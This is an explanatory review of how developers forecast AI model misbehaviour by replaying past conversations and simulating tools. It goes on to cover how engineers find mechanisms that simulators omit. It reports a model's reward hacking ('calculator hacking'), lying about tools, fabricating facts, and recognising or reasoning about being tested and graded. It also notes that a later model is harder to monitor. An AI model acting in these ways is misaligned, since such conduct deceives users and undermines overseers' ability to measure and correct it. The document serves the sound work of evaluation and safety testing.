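1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard everything later.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a rule for recognising each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the predictions.
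5. After release, apply the same rules to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the predictions.

Williams and colleagues use X→Y to mean model X replying in conversations that began with model Y. They predict GPT-5.4's real rate of a given misbehaviour, *r*(5.4), from the simulated rate, *r*(5.4→5.2).

The same language model graded the replies before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But both rates would omit any deception the grader cannot recognise, so the prediction would look accurate even though both rates were wrong.

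### Three forecasts and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They could make forecasts for only three of these models, because GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers first removed identifying details. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and other companies' use of the models through OpenAI's programming interface, so the results give little evidence about those uses.

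Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the paper, the researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

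### Better at directions than at rates

The researchers compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

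Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation still leads, with nine correct predictions to the prompts' seven. The simulation was probably the better guide, but there are too few cases to say by how much.

Directions are easier to predict than rates because both models' rates come from simulation. An error that affects the two models equally cancels out.

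Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and those common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's predictions and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's actual rates unchanged as the forecast gives about 0.87.

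| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had expected the simulation to beat the assumption that nothing changes. They scored each predicted rate *p* by how surprising it made the real result. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* replies, the score is

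−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on a few common kinds. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools, it would have been much further behind.

The simulation's predictions were also more accurate than rates estimated from the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of harmful content. The average difference was statistically significant in the second set of predictions (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the estimates from the challenging prompts less accurate, and correcting it left the difference only just significant (p = 0.047). They made the correction after seeing the real results, so they do not count the final figure as confirmation.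 The first set of predictions, the only one made before release, was not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

The researchers argue that the simulation helps most when it matters, which is when the real rate changes substantially. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 other cases. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change. One could assume that the old rate will persist unless the simulation shows a large change. That rule would have worked very well for lying about tools but failed badly for calculator hacking.

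### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Nobody had listed this behaviour in advance. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of a simulated release would have found it before the actual release. Replay can reveal an unlisted failure because the candidate model itself writes the replies, so the old conversations only have to contain situations that provoke the behaviour, not examples of it.

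The evidence for this ability is a single case, found in retrospect. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common. The audit might have missed a rarer or better-hidden behaviour.

Even after the behaviour was on the list, the simulation mispredicted its rate. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall of about 85% when the rate in fact tripled. In a service that sends 10 million replies a day, the developer would have expected 170 cases a day and got about 3,500.

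### Two sources of error

A prediction can be wrong because the replay differs technically from the live service, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 reply in conversations that had begun with GPT-5.4. The ratio of predicted to real rate then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

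Only the conversations differ in the first factor; the model and replay software are the same. In the second, the conversations come from the same release, so a difference suggests that the replay environment affected the rate. The two errors can cancel out. For example, if using old conversations doubled the rate and the environment halved it, the prediction would be exactly right by chance.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. If so, the worst errors are an engineering problem and could shrink quickly.

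A developer can compare a new model's simulated and real rates only after release, when there are real conversations with it. Before then, the developer can check the simulation by running it on the current model, whose real rates are known. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 replies, while its real rate was 56.0. This gap was a warning that the simulation understated harassment, as it later did for GPT-5.4.

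Applying only the simulated change to the known rate does not reliably correct the prediction, because the environment's error was not the same for both models. For harassment, this method gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 ≈ 54, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original prediction of 36.5. But for help with non-violent crime, it gives about 8, which is further from the real 11.4 than the uncorrected prediction of 12.0.

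Changes in the conversations over time also matter. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents that act through tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. But the record contains only the responses to the old model's actions, and the new model may act differently.

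Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulating model four kinds of information:

- The original session, so that an identical action gets an identical response, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run many commands for real.
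- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services, to see what a request would probably have returned.

They then showed a third model, based on GPT-5.4, the same opening with a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds, that rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This is stronger evidence than the test of telling endings apart, because the misbehaviour rate is what the developer wants to know.

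The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, so the simulator has the least useful information where the new model's behaviour has changed most.

A response can also look right and be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models a system's current data, a tool call and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the real code. The models predicted the resulting data correctly in 99–100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10–23% when it changed something.

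Many of these errors would be invisible to the agent. In 50–64% of their failures on calls that made three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply. For example, a simulated calendar might confirm a booking and then show the room as free, and a judge reading only the confirmation would find nothing wrong.

These results probably understate what OpenAI's simulator can do. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning modes off and required exact matches even for values such as timestamps, which nobody can predict without running the code. OpenAI's simulator can run much of the code. Liu and colleagues' warning applies most to actions that change outside systems, such as sending a message or altering a customer's record.

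Recorded behaviour also helps more than documentation. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) built two simulators of Lark, a workplace app, and compared them with 50 recorded calls to the real app. The simulator built from documentation alone correctly accepted or rejected 58% of the calls. It rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had worked and accepted 8 of the 25 that had failed.

For the second simulator, the researchers made many real calls, including deliberately faulty ones with missing fields or contradictory values. They then had a language model write a program to reproduce the responses. The program's responses were correct for 94% of the calls. The test covered only one app, but the result makes sense because documentation often leaves out how a tool handles errors. Williams and colleagues note that agents often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly, so a simulated tool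 that accepts every call removes a common trigger of the misbehaviour the simulation is meant to predict.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test misleading if it changes how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each session and judged whether it was a test or real use. It classed 98.9–100% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

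The other two measures used the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before replying. In tests of good behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested for this in 1.2–26.8% of sessions, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how someone might be monitoring or grading it, which the researchers call "metagaming", in 0.84–76% of ordinary test sessions and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

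This is a clear advantage over written tests, at least for chat. For agents, inconsistent responses from the simulated tools can reveal that a replay is artificial. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this and says that models are getting better at noticing the inconsistencies, so later models may detect a simulator that GPT-5.4 did not.

The same post reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and thinks the difference depends partly on what the model believes the test is for. A developer therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that its real behaviour will be worse.

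### Later predictions and outside checks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report issued at release, estimates from replayed conversations that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard acts. OpenAI warns that the method is experimental and sometimes has significant biases. The replay also showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that some of these were false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations.

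In replays of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, almost always in minor ways. More serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and neither reached the most serious level.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That may be a real improvement, but OpenAI also writes in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Transformer reports that Astra relies less on its chain of thought and much more often mentions being tested. In Williams and colleagues' study, the graders read the chain of thought to detect deception. If Astra's graders also depend on it, the drop in flags could be partly due to less visible reasoning.

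Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies in 100,000 of these chats. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

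Outside auditors usually cannot read the chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. Outsiders can get a rough idea of which problems are common, but cannot reliably estimate how often each one occurs. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

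No outside group appears to have repeated the main study, either at OpenAI or with another company's private conversations. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to report on OpenAI's evaluations and internal use of its models. That report could test some of the same claims, but it would not replicate the study.

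### Failures outside the old conversations

Replay can miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Even the real conversations after release give limited reassurance. The audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, so Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. A kind that common would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting every kind that appears at least 10 times, and calculator hacking is the main evidence that it would.

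A larger sample of old conversations still leaves out uses that do not exist yet. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain no requests to do so. People may also bring harder or riskier tasks to a model once they learn that it can do them. The researchers got good results with a series of similar models, and they warn against relying on the method when a model's abilities or tools change sharply.

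Finally, the method tests one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so a replay can't show how the new model's replies would affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly more in every message, and after 30 messages some of them stop questioning its advice. A replay would show the more flattering replies but miss their cumulative effect, because the users were responding to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but this required simulating the users too, which introduces the problems of role-played users.

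One of the forecasts may show this limit. The predicted rate at which GPT-5.4 would encourage harmful emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, close to GPT-5.2's real rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's real rate was 32.1. Dependence plausibly builds up over a long relationship with a model, although the replay environment could also have caused the error.

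## Finding failure mechanisms that the simulator does not contain

Searching a simulator for longer can only find failures that the simulator can produce, just as a larger sample of old conversations can only cover existing uses. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, relate this to the "pesticide paradox" of software testing. If engineers fix bugs until a system passes a set of tests, the system is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

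To find an omitted mechanism, a developer needs information from outside the simulator, such as engineers' knowledge, a second simulator, recordings of real use or physical tests.

### Listing what could go wrong

The cheapest time to find an omission is before anyone builds the simulator. Engineers have several standard ways to do this.

A *phenomena identification and ranking table*, or PIRT, is a list of physical effects ranked by importance. Nuclear engineers developed the method in the late 1980s for computer models of reactor accidents. A panel of experts starts with one scenario and one quantity to predict, such as a robot's stopping distance on wet pavement. The panel lists every physical effect that might change that quantity, then rates how important each effect is and how well it is understood. The developer then checks whether the simulator includes the important effects. Any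 missing effect needs a model, and if it is poorly understood, it needs an experiment first.

A PIRT for Schiaparelli's descent would probably have listed the parachute's swinging if someone on the panel had known NASA's wind-tunnel results. But the panel's ratings are opinions, and averaging them can hide one expert's correct warning.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, why, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can put the failures in the wrong order, with a common nuisance (3 × 7 × 5 = 105) ranked above a rare fatal failure (10 × 2 × 3 = 60).

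FMEA usually covers one broken part at a time, so it can miss accidents in which no part breaks. In the Hakuto-R accident, for example, the altitude sensor worked, and the filter that rejected its reading worked as designed.

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, covers such accidents by examining how a system is controlled. For the delivery robot, it would have four steps:

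1. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. Here the loss is a collision, and the dangerous state is being too close to an obstacle to stop.
2. They draw the control loop. The camera sends images to the software, the software commands the brakes, and the brakes slow the robot.
3. They consider how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or the wrong length.
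4. They trace each unsafe command back around the loop to look for causes.

| Problem with the brake command | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The software mistakes the obstacle for a shadow |
| It comes when the path is clear | The software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a cyclist runs into the robot from behind |
| It comes too late | The software processes images slowly, or the camera stops sending them for a moment |
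| It ends too soon | The obstacle drops below the camera's view as the robot approaches |

Camera dropout appears in the third row. The analysts can identify it without having seen it happen, because they start from a late command and work back to everything that could delay it. The developer can then ask the manufacturer how long the camera might go without sending an image, or measure this on a test bench.

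STPA does not estimate how likely any of these causes is, and it often produces more of them than a team can model. Analysts can also trace only the control loops they drew. If their diagram of a driverless taxi left out the remote assistant, they would not consider that the assistant could give a wrong answer, like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

### Injecting faults

A developer who suspects that a camera's images might stop arriving can test the effect without modelling the camera's electronics. In *fault injection*, the developer deliberately changes what one component sends to another. This requires a list of the connections between components and a list of faults to try on each, such as missing, late, frozen or corrupted messages. A small program placed at the connection creates each fault during a simulated run, and the developer records which faults the system survives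 and for how long.

For the delivery robot, the program would block the camera's images just as an obstacle appears. At 4.1 m/s the robot stops with 8 cm to spare, a distance it covers in 0.02 seconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second sends one every 0.033 seconds, so losing a single image as the obstacle appears would cause a collision. At 3.5 m/s the robot could tolerate a gap of 0.22 seconds, and at 2.8 m/s a gap of 0.52 seconds. These figures are the same whether the gap comes from a loose plug, an overheated chip or a software crash.

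The same approach would probably have exposed the weakness in Schiaparelli's guidance software. Engineers could have held the motion sensor's saturation flag on for one second in simulation, without knowing what might cause it to stay on. A developer can test a language-model agent in the same way, by making a simulated tool time out, return an error, or report success without doing the work.

Fault injection doesn't show how often a fault occurs in reality, so a developer may slow a robot down to guard against a fault that never happens. It can also mislead if one cause has several effects and the developer injects only one of them. Boeing's MCAS tests, for example, reproduced the stabiliser's movement but none of the accompanying alerts.

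A developer can reduce this problem by injecting the fault as close to its cause as possible. If Boeing had fed a false sensor reading into a simulator that included all the systems using that reading, the alerts would have appeared without anyone having to list them.

### Comparing simulators

Two simulators built by different teams may omit different things. A developer can run the same tests in both and investigate those that pass in one and fail in the other.

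In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping program in three simulators, each time on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in the other two, Donkey and BeamNG.

Such differences are common. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The results often differed, including on whether the car violated safety requirements.

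A disagreement between simulators can help locate an omission if the developer knows how they differ. In *SimFusion*, the simplified simulator gave one driving system the exact position of every obstacle, while the detailed one gave it simulated laser scans. If the system fails only in the detailed simulator, the developer should check whether the cause is perception or the vehicle's physics, which the simplified simulator also approximates.

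Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether a pair of simulators, which they call "digital siblings", predicts failures better than one. They used three driving programs, each trained on two kinds of images, which made six cases. The method had four steps:

1. Generate difficult roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity.
2. Run each simulator's roads in the other one too.
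3. Group the roads by their number of bends and sharpest curve, and calculate each group's failure rate in each simulator.
4. Multiply the two rates to get a combined prediction.

The researchers compared the predictions with results from Donkey, a simulator that closely models a real one-sixteenth-scale car. In four of the six cases, the combined failure rates correlated better with Donkey's than either simulator's did alone. In the best case, the correlation was 0.71 for the pair, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the separate simulators. In another, it was only 0.57, compared with 0.56 for the better simulator. In one case, the pair did worse than both. Because Donkey is a simulator, the study doesn't show how well the pair would have predicted the physical car's failures.

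Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates reduces false alarms, but it is the wrong way to find mechanisms that one simulator omits. If a group of roads always causes a failure in one simulator and never in the other, the combined rate is 1 × 0 = 0. This removes the warning, even though the simulator in which the car failed may be the only one that contains the mechanism.

Sorokin and colleagues' newer method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both show a failure. The researchers then tested each of these failures five times in a third simulator, and 70% recurred every time, compared with 65% for digital siblings. Of the failures found in only one simulator, 47% recurred every time in both of the others.

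The researchers also searched for roads on which the simulators gave different results. They used those roads to train a program that predicts disagreements and skips them, which saves time when the goal is to find failures common to all simulators. A developer looking for omissions would study the disagreements instead of skipping them. Many would come from software bugs or timing problems, so the developer should first repeat each run to see whether the difference persists.

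Simulators can agree because they have the same omission, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so neither can show a failure that depends on the car's body bending. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also gave all three simulators the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather, so none of their tests could have revealed a failure caused by rain on the camera lens. Developers of different simulators also tend to make similar simplifications, such as leaving out the robot's battery or the delay in its sensors. If neither simulator models camera dropouts, the delivery robot will stop in time in both.

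### Searching real recordings

Recordings of real use include the effects of mechanisms that nobody modelled. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, describe a way to search them for situations that caused a failure in simulation. The developer needs a set of real images with labels giving the position, direction and type of each object, and a map of the area. The search then works as follows:

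1. The developer describes the failure as a short program, such as "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead, not in an intersection".
2. The search software turns the description into mathematical constraints.
3. It checks whether each image's labels satisfy them, and returns the images that match.
4. The developer runs the vehicle's perception software on those images to see whether the failure recurs.

The researchers tested the search on 700 images from Boston with five traffic scenarios, and had three people search the same images by hand. The software found every image that all three people had chosen, plus 20 more. Twelve were correct matches that people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of labelling errors, such as a pedestrian labelled as in an intersection when the image showed them on the pavement. The search took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour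 for all five, so the software mainly saved labour.

The study tested only the search, not whether simulated failures recurred on the matching images. For one scenario, a car cutting in from the next lane, there were no matching images. The developer therefore knows which data to collect next, but cannot yet confirm the simulated failure. The method also works only for single moments, so it cannot find a failure that develops over several seconds.

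As Kim and colleagues describe it, the search mainly identifies false alarms. A developer worried about omissions could reverse it by describing situations that the system handles well in simulation, finding real examples, and looking for failures among them. But a search of labelled images would still miss the delivery robot's camera dropout, because a dropout leaves no image to label. The developer would have to search the robot's raw logs for gaps between images.

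Another approach is to rebuild a whole recorded run in simulation. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes software that recreates a drone's flight from its log, then changes the scene to make it more dangerous. The robot maker ANYbotics adapted the software for its four-legged robot and evaluated it for six months. MazraehKhatiri reports that the tests revealed weaknesses that manual testing had missed, and that the company now requires them before each release.

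The harder scenes can only contain what the simulator models. But if no choice of wind, obstacles or other inputs makes the simulated drone follow the recorded flight path, the simulator may be missing something.

### Learning from a few physical runs

Recordings only cover what people have already done, so a developer may need new physical tests. It makes sense to run them where they are most likely to show that the simulator is wrong. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, developed a method for choosing them:

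1. Simulate a large number of evenly spaced cases, with various amounts of random disturbance, and set aside those that fail.
2. From the remaining cases, choose a varied set in which the simulated robot covers a lot of ground or steers sharply, and run them on the real robot.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the simulated failures and the real results, so that it predicts the risk of failure in every case.
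4. Run another physical test where the model predicts success, as far as possible from earlier tests. Update the model and repeat.

The last step runs the physical tests on cases that look safe, because an omission from the simulator would cause false confidence in those cases. This differs from an ordinary search for failures, which concentrates on cases that look dangerous.

The researchers tried the method on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and on a small racing car that follows a winding path. The arm's simulator left out the limits of the arm's reach, and the car's simulator left out tyres slipping sideways. The researchers used 20 physical runs for the arm and 30 for the car, then tested the predictions on 20 new physical runs of each.

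| | Simulation only | With physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: real failures predicted | 11% | 89% |
| Arm: real successes predicted | 91% | 82% |
| Car: real failures predicted | 36% | 100% |
| Car: real successes predicted | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from very few runs. The arm failed in 9 of its 20 tests. The simulator alone predicted 1 of those failures, and the full method predicted 8. Correctly predicted successes fell from 10 of 11 to 9 of 11. This is a large improvement overall, but the researchers did not compare their method with using the same number of physical runs chosen at random, so some of the benefit may have come from just having real data.

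A developer could use the car's results to choose a speed limit without adding tyre slip to the simulator. But the method works best when the omitted mechanism affects a whole region of cases, as slipping does at high speeds. The delivery robot's rare dropout can happen at any speed, and thirty physical runs would have only a 3% chance of including a dropout.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

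Koopman and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate simulator would not solve the problem of rare events. Once engineers know that an event matters, they can simulate it as often as they like, but they first have to learn that it exists. Simulation does not reduce the distance that someone must drive to observe it, though it does allow much of that driving to be done in ordinary vehicles with human drivers.

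The delivery robot's developer could do something similar by having a person push the robot's camera around on a cart. About 3,000 encounters would give a 95% chance of recording at least one dropout, with no risk of a collision. This method would miss the dropouts if vibration from the robot's own motor caused them.

However much data a developer collects, some kinds of failure may still be missing. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an idea of how many. Suppose a company has recorded 500 anomalies, such as emergency stops and wrong turns, and sorted them into types. Some types occurred dozens of times, but 12 occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is

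*N*₁ / *n* = 12 / 500 = 2.4%,

where *n* is the number of anomalies and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

This works because if we remove one of the 500 anomalies at random, its type will be missing from the other 499 only if the removed anomaly was one of the 12. The probability of that is 12 in 500.

The general proof is similar. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all anomalies, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* anomalies is *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *n* gives

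E[*N*₁] / *n* = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the chance that an anomaly belongs to a type absent from *n* − 1 other anomalies. On average, the estimate therefore equals the chance that the 500th anomaly is of a new type, and exceeds the chance for the 501st by less than 0.1 percentage points.

An estimate based on only 12 types is uncertain. If another 8 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 4.5%. If each anomaly has a 2.4% chance of being a new type, a company that records 50 anomalies a week should expect about one new type in the next week, so it has good reason to keep looking.

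The estimate does not measure how dangerous the unseen types of anomaly are. It also depends on how engineers sort anomalies into types. If they put every late stop into one type, a stop caused by a camera dropout will not count as new. Failures that leave no trace in the company's logs do not affect the estimate.

The calculation also assumes that anomalies occur independently and that the next one comes from the same mixture of types as the first 500. If one storm causes 40 similar anomalies, they are not independent. A new city, season, software update or setting can change the mixture. For example, if the company recorded its 500 anomalies with robots limited to 2 m/s and then raises the limit to 4.1 m/s, the 2.4% no longer applies.

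## Comparing simulated predictions with observed behaviour

A search for omissions can't prove that none remain, so a developer also has to compare the simulator's predictions with what the real system does. The result depends on what the developer measures, since a simulator can match reality closely by one measure while missing every failure.

### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison has five steps, shown here for the delivery robot:

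1. State the context of use. The developer is choosing a speed limit for dry, level pavement, where the robot must stop within 3 m.
2. Write down the predictions and the tolerance, and don't change them later. At 4.1 m/s the prediction is 2.92 m, so the real robot may overshoot it by at most 8 cm. At 3.5 m/s the prediction is 2.23 m and the tolerance is 77 cm.
3. Match the conditions. The real and simulated robots need the same speed, load, software and obstacle, and the same rule for passing. The developer records anything that can't be matched.
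4. Repeat each case in simulation and in reality, to measure how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the results with the tolerance, and report every case.

A developer who has seen the real results can usually find a reason to widen the tolerance, discard a run that doesn't match or recalibrate the simulator until its predictions fit. OpenAI guarded against this in its deployment simulation by registering its predictions for GPT-5.4 before the team looked at the real rates.

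A few real runs can seem to agree with the simulator even when its prediction is far off. Suppose the simulator predicts 90% success and the real robot succeeds five times out of five. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish agreement, the developer should check that the whole range of plausible real success rates is within the tolerance.

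### A pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real tests of a car running a 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving program. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated, and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

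Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven to repeat on a test track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Two of the seven had failed in simulation. Three "marginal" cases had passed, although cases with similar timings had failed, and two "safe" cases had passed along with those closest to them in timing. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs.

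| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
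| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulated failures were a useful guide to where the real car was dangerous. Five of their eight track runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. But Marginal 3, which had 5.85 m of clearance in simulation, came within 1.94 m on one track run. Its other two runs were close to the prediction, one of them within 12 cm. A developer who ran it only once could have concluded that the simulator was accurate or that it was wrong by almost 4 m.

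Marginal 3 had more simulated clearance than Safe 1, so clearance did not predict this near miss. The failures among similar cases were a better predictor.

A two-by-two table counts how often the verdicts agreed:

| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 | 1 (false confidence) |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 (false alarms) | 5 |

The verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. This figure is a poor summary because it depends heavily on how many tests of each kind the researchers chose. If a real system fails in 5 of 1,000 runs and the simulator predicts success in all 1,000, the verdicts agree 99.5% of the time even though the simulator predicted none of the failures.

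Two other rates are more informative. If *a* runs are safe in both, *b* are safe only in simulation, and *d* are unsafe in both, then

- *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the share of simulated passes that are unsafe in reality, here 1/15 or 7%.
- *b*/(*b* + *d*) is the share of real failures that the simulator missed, here 1/6 or 17%.

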